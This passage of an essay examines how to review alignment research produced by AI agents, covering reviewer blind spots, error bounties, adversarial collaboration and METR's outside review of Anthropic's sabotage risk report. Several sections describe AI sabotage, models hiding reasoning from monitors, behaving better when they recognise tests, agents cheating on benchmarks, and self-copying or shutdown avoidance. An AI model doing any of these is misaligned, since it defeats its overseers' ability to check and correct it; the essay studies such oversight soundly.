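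The design of the study also pushed the agents toward similar methods. The ban on data from larger models left the small model's own answers as an obvious source of data, and every agent could see on the leaderboard which methods scored best. An agent that began with a human idea could drop it after a fair trial if something else clearly worked better. The 98% therefore partly reflects the rules and the leaderboard, and the 100 similar methods shouldn't be counted as independent decisions to trust the literature.

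The novelty scores are weak evidence too. They cover only two of the failures, and the judge was a language model that had presumably been trained on much the same literature, so it might miss what was original about an unusual idea, whoever had it. The agents also produced methods that the judge rated much more novel when they had to, so their conventional choices were at least partly a habit they could break.

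Chen and colleagues also measured the variety of the agents' ideas. It stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while the scores kept rising. They assigned each method to one of the common families for that failure, using a classification that Claude Opus 4.8 had drawn up from the literature. This is a sensible way to sort 1,601 methods, but it only measures variety among approaches already in the literature.

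Chen and colleagues' choice of problems is more revealing than their choice of methods. They picked failures that were plausible in a deployed model and already widely studied. That makes sense for an experiment that needs benchmarks, but it excludes failures nobody has studied. They recognise this, and suggest training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier models. This could well help, but the model would learn only from failures somebody had noticed. If people had overlooked a certain kind of failure in every earlier model, it would learn to overlook that kind too.

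### How closeness affects judgement

Research on how scientists judge grant proposals suggests that it would be a mistake to exclude reviewers who know an area well, even if they tend to share its blind spots. However, the two largest studies disagree about whether these reviewers are too kind or too harsh.

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) found that reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), reports that excluding the closest reviewers would have lowered the average quality of the funded projects by about 3%.

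Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, an earlier draft of the paper, explains how to separate the effects of expertise and bias. If close reviewers are simply better informed, having them on the committee should help good applications and hurt bad ones. If they are biased in favour of their area, it should help both. Li used almost 100,000 applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

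A simple comparison would have been misleading, because better scientists get more citations. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting whom the same number of committee members had cited, and looked at how many of those members were permanent. Permanent members had similar qualifications to temporary ones but more influence. In the draft, each additional permanent member who was close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation in the quality of the application. (The published figures may differ.)

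Li measured quality mainly by later citations, including citations of work that the NIH had declined to fund. Citations are a good test of whether reviewers can spot research their field will value, but they can't reveal a blind spot the whole field shares. If everyone in an area accepts the same false assumption, they will keep citing papers that make it, and a reviewer who favours those papers will look like a good judge.

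In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran their experiment in a real grant competition for research on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. Each of 142 researchers scored 15 proposals randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without knowing who had written them or how anyone else had scored them. The closest evaluators scored proposals 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant evaluators did.

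Different conditions may explain the conflict. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were and discussed the applications as a committee, which Boudreau and colleagues say makes it hard to isolate the effect of intellectual closeness. Their own evaluators worked alone and judged anonymous proposals. A reviewer might well be strict about a method they know well and still want their own area to be funded.

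Boudreau and colleagues think the closest experts gave lower scores because they saw more of the problems. They found no stronger reaction to the very closest proposals, or to original ones that might compete with the evaluator's work, as they would have expected if evaluators were protecting their own territory. When they ranked the 150 proposals using only the scores from each one's closest evaluators, a typical proposal moved about 32 places from its rank based on all the evaluators' scores. The evidence that the closest experts' ranking was better is indirect, because nobody knew how good the proposals were.

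Boudreau and colleagues also found that evaluators marked down the most novel fifth of proposals, and that those far from the topic did this about as much as those close to it. Some of these proposals may have deserved their low marks, since the study couldn't rule out that very new ideas are worse on average. But if the low marks were a mistake, recruiting evaluators from neighbouring specialties would have done little to correct it. All the evaluators were leading medical researchers, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people from a completely different discipline would have done the same.

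Both studies support keeping close experts on panels that review alignment research. Somebody who has trained models to be less sycophantic will know that a fixed template can spoil the training data, which a newcomer may not realize. Neither study tested for errors that every close expert missed, so they can't show how common such errors are or whether a more distant reviewer would have found them.

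A reviewer who does see such an error still has to persuade the others. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities could revise their scores for research projects after seeing other people's. Whether the other scores came from people in a similar field or a distant one made no measurable difference, but evaluators were more likely to lower a score after seeing criticism than to raise one after seeing praise. This slightly helps a lone outsider with a valid objection. An outsider with a bad objection could presumably lower a sound paper's scores in the same way, although for a safety decision that is usually the less harmful mistake.

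### Reasons to expect less overlap

Alignment researchers argue with each other a lot, which is the strongest evidence that they aren't a single community with a single blind spot. Carlsmith reports that some people think conceptual research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, who complains that people argued for a decade about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano and couldn't tell who was right.

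When two researchers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the other has noticed the error. A reviewer who thinks benchmarks are poor measures of real safety would question the measure in the August study before reading the results. In the invented example, this reviewer can see some errors that the rest of the panel can't, and the lab could find such a person within the field.

This helps only if the lab invites reviewers who disagree with it. The reviewers at any one company can mostly take the same side even when the field is divided, because people tend to join organisations whose approach they believe in. A reviewer's objection also has to be specific to the study. If they reject every benchmark study for the same reason, the lab can't learn from their rejection of one study whether it is worse than the others. Reviewers who disagree can still share assumptions. Two researchers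 might disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its developers while both assuming that a deceptive model would have one stable goal.

Human reviewers do at least vary in what they criticise. In Kim and colleagues' study, they repeated each other much less than the AI reviewers did, and they raised many valid points that all three AI reviewers missed, so the two groups' blind spots did not fully overlap. But reviewers who criticise different things can still share blind spots. For example, a paper might have 100 errors, 20 of which neither of its two reviewers could ever have seen. If each reviewer mentions only five of the other 80, their lists will often have nothing in common.

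Another reason to expect less overlap is that AI systems may make mistakes no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this, and they also argue that training leaves the mistakes people don't notice. Both claims can be true, but the reviewer fails for a different reason in each case. Reviewers miss the mistakes left by training because they share the agent's false belief. They can miss a mistake no person would make even if they believe nothing false, because no colleague has ever made it and they don't think to check for it.

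Unfamiliar mistakes are probably easier to deal with than shared assumptions. Nobody needed to change their view of alignment to agree that the agents' shortcuts in the April study were cheating, and people who know a lot about how models fail will be especially good at spotting the next such shortcut. A reviewer who points out a shared assumption may still be ignored, because the other reviewers think it is true.

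Experiments can also expose an assumption that everyone shares. When Chen and colleagues' agents trained against a single prompt-injection benchmark, the poor results on two others were clear regardless of what anyone had expected. This protection is weakest for the conceptual work Carlsmith describes, where people have to decide before any test is possible. It also depends on somebody thinking of the right experiment. The dropped analyses in the sycophancy example would stay hidden until someone gave a model a week's work and compared what it had found with what it reported.

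### Telling a blind spot from a hard problem

A lab could give the same papers to a model and a group of alignment researchers, then count the errors that both missed. Suppose the papers contain 100 known errors, of which the model misses 40 and the researchers miss 50. If the misses were unrelated, about 20 errors would be missed by both (0.4 × 0.5 × 100). Finding 35 would show that the model and the researchers tend to miss the same errors.

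That result wouldn't show why the researchers and the model missed the same 35 errors. Some errors, such as a slip in a long calculation, are hard for everybody, and any two groups will tend to miss those. To find out whether the 35 errors reflect the field's way of thinking, the lab would need a comparison group with similar ability but different training. If capable statisticians also missed nearly all of the 35, the errors are probably just difficult, and more time or better tools might help. If the statisticians found 20 of them quickly, the researchers and the model probably share a blind spot.

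Choosing the errors is hard, because a mistake the whole field now knows about is no longer a blind spot. The best material is probably work that looked sound when it appeared but later turned out to be wrong. The model's training data would have to end before anyone discovered the error. The researchers can't forget what they know, so the lab would need to use reviews written at the time, which some machine-learning conferences publish. Those reviewers had less time than a lab would give them, so a fair comparison would have to limit the model and the statisticians in the same way.

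## Adversarial reviewers and reviewers from other fields

A lab that suspects its reviewers share a blind spot could change what it rewards them for or choose different reviewers. An adversarial reviewer is assigned to find what is wrong, and often earns more for finding it. A reviewer trained in a field other than alignment research may know things the usual reviewers don't. People often propose the two together, but they address different problems, because the incentive affects only how hard reviewers look, while the outside training affects only what they know.

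In the invented honesty example, false answers fell from 30% to 6% because the model had stopped answering half of the questions. An alignment researcher paid a bonus for each serious error they found would probably rerun the scoring program and search the training data for leaks. But if they also thought of honesty as the absence of false answers, the bonus wouldn't lead them to count the evasive ones. A survey researcher might count them immediately, because skipped questions are a standard problem in surveys. But a survey researcher who hoped the lab would hire them again might mention the point politely late in the review and not press it.

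### Paying people to find errors

The best-documented attempt to change the incentive is ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), a psychology project that pays people to look for mistakes in influential papers, much as software companies pay hackers who report security holes. According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and sharing their data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. The project's staff decide how serious each reported error is, so a reviewer can't earn a bonus just by claiming to have found errors.

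Malte Elson, the psychologist who leads ERROR, illustrates the need for it with a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that influenced European austerity policies. A key calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries the authors had meant to use. Thomas Herndon, a PhD student, found the error three years later while trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintain that their overall conclusion is sound. Herndon was an economist, and nobody had offered him a bounty. He had the data and a reason to redo the calculations, which most readers of a published paper lack.

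In ERROR's first completed review, the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack found only minor errors in a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel. Wessel then ran a simulation that estimated a 96% chance that his dataset still contained at least one undiscovered error. Both men later discussed the review in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. ERROR needs authors' consent, partly because only they can supply the data and code. By August 2024, just 17 of the 134 authors it had selected had agreed.

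The ERROR project planned about 100 reviews in four years. Elson reported four in a letter that Gelman (2025) published as *The ERROR project*, and one of them had found a major error affecting a core conclusion. With so few papers, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 80%. Authors who volunteer for review are also probably more careful than average.

An AI lab could arrange this kind of review more easily because it doesn't need its agents' consent and already has their code, data and logs. Ian Hussey, one of ERROR's founders, says that suitable reviewers are often PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, who may put their careers at risk by casting doubt on a senior colleague's paper. Reviewing an agent's work might reduce that risk, since an agent can't hold a grudge, but people at the lab that published the result could still resent the criticism,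 and in a small field the reviewer may hope to work there next.

A bonus also has to be large to change how hard people look. Suppose that 30% of papers contain one serious error, and that a second day's work would raise a reviewer's chance of finding it from 30% to 50%. With a bonus of $2,500, the extra eight hours would earn the reviewer an average of:

$$0.3 \times (0.5 - 0.3) \times \$2{,}500 = \$150$$

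That is about $19 an hour. For the second day to pay $150 an hour, the rate in the August study, the bonus would have to be $20,000. The probabilities are invented. With smaller bonuses, a reviewer would make more money by running the same quick checks on many papers, which would leave the hard errors unfound. ERROR's base fee reduces this problem, but its budget for larger rewards is small. The University of Bern's *ERROR* page lists total funding of 250,000 francs, or 2,500 francs for each planned review, including the payments to authors.

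Bounties can also produce false alarms. Imagine 100 papers, 30 of which contain a serious error. Ordinary reviewers find nine of the 30 and report no false errors. Reviewers working for a bounty find 18, but also report serious errors in 14 of the 70 sound papers. Somebody then has to check 32 reports, 44% of which are wrong. At four hours per report and $150 an hour, this would take 128 hours and cost about $19,000, plus the bounties. Finding nine additional serious errors could easily be worth that, as long as the person checking the reports can tell which are right.

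Christiano's point that it is easier to confirm a flaw than to find one applies well to a missing row in a spreadsheet, and to most of what ERROR looks for, such as code that doesn't match the text. It applies less well to a reviewer's claim that a test does not measure honesty. To decide whether that claim deserves a bonus, the lab has to make the same judgement that it wanted the reviewer to check.

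### Opponents who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, ideally one that both sides accept as decisive before they see the results. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, present this as a way to settle scientific disputes that otherwise drag on. Bowes (2025) reports one such collaboration, which ran two studies with 6,181 American participants on whether political ideology is related to rigid beliefs. The researchers registered the rival hypotheses in advance and defined rigidity as updating beliefs less in response to evidence.

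Two people who disagreed about the honesty result could do something similar. They might write 200 new questions, agree on how to count an evasive answer, and each predict how many true answers the model would give. The critic would have to say what result would change their mind, which an ordinary review doesn't require. The agent's supporter couldn't dismiss the measure afterwards, having helped to choose it.

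In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a harder test of the idea. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), describes a "concerned" group of 11 domain experts and a "skeptical" group of two domain experts and nine superforecasters (generalists with unusually good records of predicting events). For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median participant spent 80 hours in the skeptical group and 31 in the concerned group.

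The two groups' views hardly moved towards each other. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't the reason for their changes. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

FRI also asked the participants to look for cruxes (questions whose answers would change their minds), mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was expected to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Another strong one was whether an evaluation group would find that AI systems had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics generally gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps but said that real demonstrations would shift their views.

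Adversarial review of research may still work. FRI's two groups were forecasting events decades away and couldn't run an experiment to settle anything, whereas the two sides in the honesty dispute could have their answer within a week. An overall safety assessment lies somewhere between these cases, because parts of it are testable, but somebody also has to decide how strongly a chain of argument supports the conclusion. That is close to what FRI's two groups couldn't agree on. Rosenberg (2025) published the FRI study in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

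### METR's review of a safety report

In October 2025, Anthropic published something close to an overall safety assessment, along with an outside review by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. The assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage is a separate subject from honest error, but the review is a rare public record of outsiders checking a developer's safety argument with access to confidential evidence.

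METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR's staff read the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from the company's alignment tests, and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. They also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions they wanted to rely on and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. METR could check some of what it received much better than the rest.

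| What METR wanted to know | What it had to go on |
|---|---|
| Whether the redactions hid anything important | Both versions of the report |
| Whether Anthropic's automated monitors were accurate | Evidence that Anthropic supplied on request |
| How much more computing went into training Opus 4 than earlier models | Anthropic's estimates, which METR couldn't verify directly |
| Whether Anthropic's answers about its assumptions were true | An interview with one employee |
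| Whether staff had reported breaches of the safety policy related to sabotage | Anthropic's statement that they hadn't |

METR had wanted to interview several employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic openly called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview provides little reassurance.

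One of METR's questions nevertheless led Anthropic to find a mistake. Anthropic had first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. If training penalises a model for what it writes while reasoning, the model may learn to write something harmless-looking, and people can then learn less by reading it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could prompt this correction without finding the faulty record itself, but it needed to ask about an assumption the argument relied on and to have the standing to expect a proper answer.

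The published review lists nine minor and three significant disagreements, down from 17 and six in an earlier version, although some of the final ones were new. In one significant disagreement, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, while METR thought that reasoning about a misaligned goal might be simple enough for the model to do "instinctively", without writing it out. METR objected for a similar reason to Anthropic's confidence that recognising the alignment tests as tests hadn't improved the model's behaviour. It also said that the report didn't explain how Anthropic had decided that some harmful actions, including interference with safety research, would be too complex for the model.

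Two of METR's minor points apply directly to reviewing alignment research. Anthropic had cited experiments in which auditors found problems that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that those behaviours were broad, common, easily triggered and surprising, so finding them gave little evidence of whether auditors would catch a subtle or rare problem. METR also thought the report should have covered less about whether a model could spoil particular experiments and more about whether it could steer the direction of a safety team's work.

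METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, despite three significant objections. Its agreement is not necessarily a sign of weak opposition, because a reviewer who always rejects the conclusion is no more informative than one who always accepts it. The list of disputes lets other people judge whether the objections should have lowered METR's confidence more.

There are better reasons to worry about METR's independence. Anthropic reviewed the text under a nondisclosure agreement before it was published. Anthropic made no changes, and METR understood that the review was meant to protect confidential information, not to approve its conclusions. But METR can do this kind of work only if companies give it access. In a forum comment, METR wrote that it had to assume good faith for many claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

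METR works on the same problems as Anthropic's safety researchers and draws on much of the same research, so it isn't a reviewer from another field. That shared background is why it could raise specific objections. A reviewer who had never heard of training pressure on a model's reasoning wouldn't have asked about it. But if METR and Anthropic share a mistaken idea of what a dangerous model would look like, ten weeks of careful questions may not expose it.

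### From visiting reviewers to resident ones

Reviews of this kind continued in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version. For the revised version, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of models automating research and development. In both cases, METR published its original and updated reviews and explained how they differed, so readers can see what it thought before Anthropic responded.

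METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several companies, none of which had the right to approve the published text. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but adds that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR wants regular outside assessments of the risks from developers' internal use of AI to become standard across the industry.

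In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that provides for outside auditors but has no legal force.

Evaluators inside a company might be able to read a training log as soon as they became curious about it, instead of sending a question and waiting for an answer. That would be a big improvement on METR's single interview. They could also see work that never reaches a report, including failed experiments and abandoned measures. But someone who spends months beside a research team will hear its explanations every day and may come to find them natural. A lab could reduce this risk by rotating the evaluators, though it would then have to train new ones. The pledges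 will also be much less useful if the company can choose the evaluators, end their contracts or stop them from publishing an unwelcome finding.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

None of these examples measures how many serious errors an adversarial reviewer would catch in alignment research. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise that could measure this, in which a red team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and a blue team looks for them.

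The medical journals described earlier planted errors in single papers. With a whole collection, the red team could also plant errors that no reader of a single paper would notice. For example, five papers might use the same faulty dataset under different names, while a sixth treats their agreement as independent confirmation. Such errors would test how well people combine evidence.

A lab could plant errors in papers to find out whether bounties are worth paying. If ordinary reviewers catch 30% of planted errors and reviewers with a bounty catch 50%, an experiment would need about 93 reviews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes one error per paper and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At eight hours per review and $150 an hour, the 186 reviews would cost about $223,000 before any bounties. The lab would also need to include some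 sound papers to count false alarms. Adding a third group, of statisticians who had never worked on alignment, would bring the cost to about $335,000.

People look harder for errors when they know they are in an error-hunting exercise. To get a realistic estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch, a lab could plant a few errors in the work it normally reviews, with the reviewers' general consent, and keep a record so that it could remove them before anyone built on the work. The planted errors would also help keep reviewers motivated, since reviewers who rarely find anything may stop expecting to.

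Like the journals, the red team can plant only mistakes it recognises, but including people from other fields would widen the range somewhat. An economist might think to plant a flaw in how the researchers selected their cases when no machine-learning specialist would.

### What outsiders have contributed

There is a good case that alignment needs knowledge from other disciplines. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgement enters at every stage, from choosing the training data to overseeing the finished system, and that researchers have barely studied that judgement's cognitive and social properties. They list five problems: biased judgement, conflicting values, limited attention, poor reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and difficulty checking work beyond one's own expertise. Psychologists and other social scientists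 have studied all five for decades. A psychologist reviewing an honesty benchmark might ask whether its graders agree with one another, or whether they would give the same grades a week later.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was considering a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on mathematical theories of how a highly capable AI should reason. Open Philanthropy asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to assess MIRI's papers. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work it might fund. Some of the advisers thought a version of the research could be valuable.

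Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 anyway, and a much larger grant the following year. It made the larger grant partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had very favourably reviewed a new MIRI paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. The new work probably changed the funder's view more than a rebuttal of the earlier reviews would have. The case also shows that a mathematician can tell whether a theorem is correct and interesting without knowing whether it would help to make an AI system safe.

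Reviewers of Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which he wrote for Open Philanthropy, disagreed widely about the risk. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises, gave a probability for each, and arrived at roughly a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from such AI by 2070. The reviewers included academic philosophers, such as David Thorstad and David Wallace, and people from AI safety, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Nate Soares, who ran MIRI. Their estimates ranged from far below 1% to well over 50%, with Thorstad near the bottom and Soares near the top.

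Carlsmith published responses alongside the reviews and later raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the most sceptical reviewers evidently hadn't persuaded him. A lab could not have got a clear verdict from this panel. The reviews were more useful as criticism, because the six premises let each reviewer say where they thought the argument failed. A safety assessment could be set out in the same way, so that a philosopher or a statistician can question one step without mastering the rest.

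People who favour outside reviewers often cite a 2010 study by Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani. They looked at 166 scientific problems that companies had posted in open contests, which attracted more than 12,000 scientists. The further a solver's field was from the problem's field, the more likely the solver was to win. This suggests that distance from a field can be an advantage.

But reviewing differs from solving in ways that weaken the comparison. The companies told the solvers what the problem was, whereas a reviewer often has to notice that there is one. The solvers also chose which problems to attempt, so a chemist who entered a biology contest presumably had some reason to think chemistry would help. A statistician whom a lab assigns to an alignment paper may have no reason to think statistics will. A contest also needs only one good answer, so the company can ignore hundreds of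 bad ones after a quick look. A lab can't dismiss criticisms of a safety claim that quickly, because the correct one may look no better than the others.

The contests do suggest letting outsiders choose what to review. A lab could publish an agent's code, data and report, and offer a bounty to anybody who found a serious flaw. People who recognised a problem from their own discipline would come forward, and the bounty would give them a reason to pursue it. Outsiders who are assigned a paper to grade may add less. In the grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, for instance, evaluators with expertise far from a topic marked down novel proposals about as much as evaluators close to it did.

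### The price of a fresh pair of eyes

FRI's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, which gives an idea of how long outsiders take to learn the subject, though that time included forecasting and discussion as well as reading. At $150 an hour, it would cost $12,000 per person. A reviewer who then did ten eight-hour reviews would cost $2,400 per review, twice as much as someone who already knew the field. A reviewer who did only one would cost $13,200.

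It therefore makes sense to use the same outsiders repeatedly, but they will gradually stop being outsiders. After 50 alignment papers, the survey researcher may have learned to see an evasive answer as a harmless refusal. A lab can get some value from an outsider's early ignorance by asking for one review before they read any background and another afterwards. Many objections in the first review will be mistaken, and a specialist could dismiss most of them in an hour. The lab should look carefully at any objection that the outsider withdrew in the second review without a good reason.

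Some work is harder to open to outside critics. METR accepted that publishing the redacted details of Anthropic's training methods would plausibly have helped competitors, and no company will give such details to everyone who wants to try for a bounty. The August study, by contrast, used small open models and mostly public benchmarks, so a lab could release nearly everything a critic would need. Outsiders could then check the experiments more easily than the safety assessment that relies on them.

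Critics who look independent may also come from the same circle. FRI found its concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which was funding the project, and through the effective altruism community, which has long promoted work on AI risk. Marie Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, two of the five people who wrote the paper urging alignment researchers to use the social sciences, also wrote the paper with Bowkis. These are sensible people to ask, but a lab that recruits through its contacts will mostly hear from people whose work those contacts already read. FRI noticed a related effect in both groups of participants, for whom one highly informative crux was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk.

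A lab could ask a statistical society or an engineering institution to nominate reviewers, and have a third party pay them. This would make the reviewers more independent, though the nominating body might not know enough about AI to pick the right people. It would make sense to match the reviewer to the likely error, with a survey researcher checking a test that relies on counting answers and a reliability engineer checking an argument that combines several safeguards. The lab can only do this for kinds of error it has anticipated, so it should leave a few places for reviewers whose relevance isn't obvious.

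Bowkis and colleagues expect better procedures to improve human judgement. They suggest choosing and training the judges carefully, building interfaces that make an agent point out its important decisions, and using adversarial review or structured discussion. One example of structured discussion is the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. But they call these measures "likely to be insufficient, as human judgement is fundamentally limited".

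This argument concerns hard-to-supervise tasks, so it doesn't count against paying somebody to find a spreadsheet error or to ask about training pressure. It has more force for questions like those that divided FRI's participants and Carlsmith's reviewers, where capable critics understood the arguments and still disagreed enormously. On such questions, a lab can add enough opponents and outsiders to hear every objection and still not know which ones are right.

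The authors therefore look to more elaborate forms of scalable oversight. In AI debate, for example, two agents argue about a claim until a human judge has to settle only one important point. The agents serve as adversarial reviewers who can work without tiring, but the judge may still find that point hard to settle.
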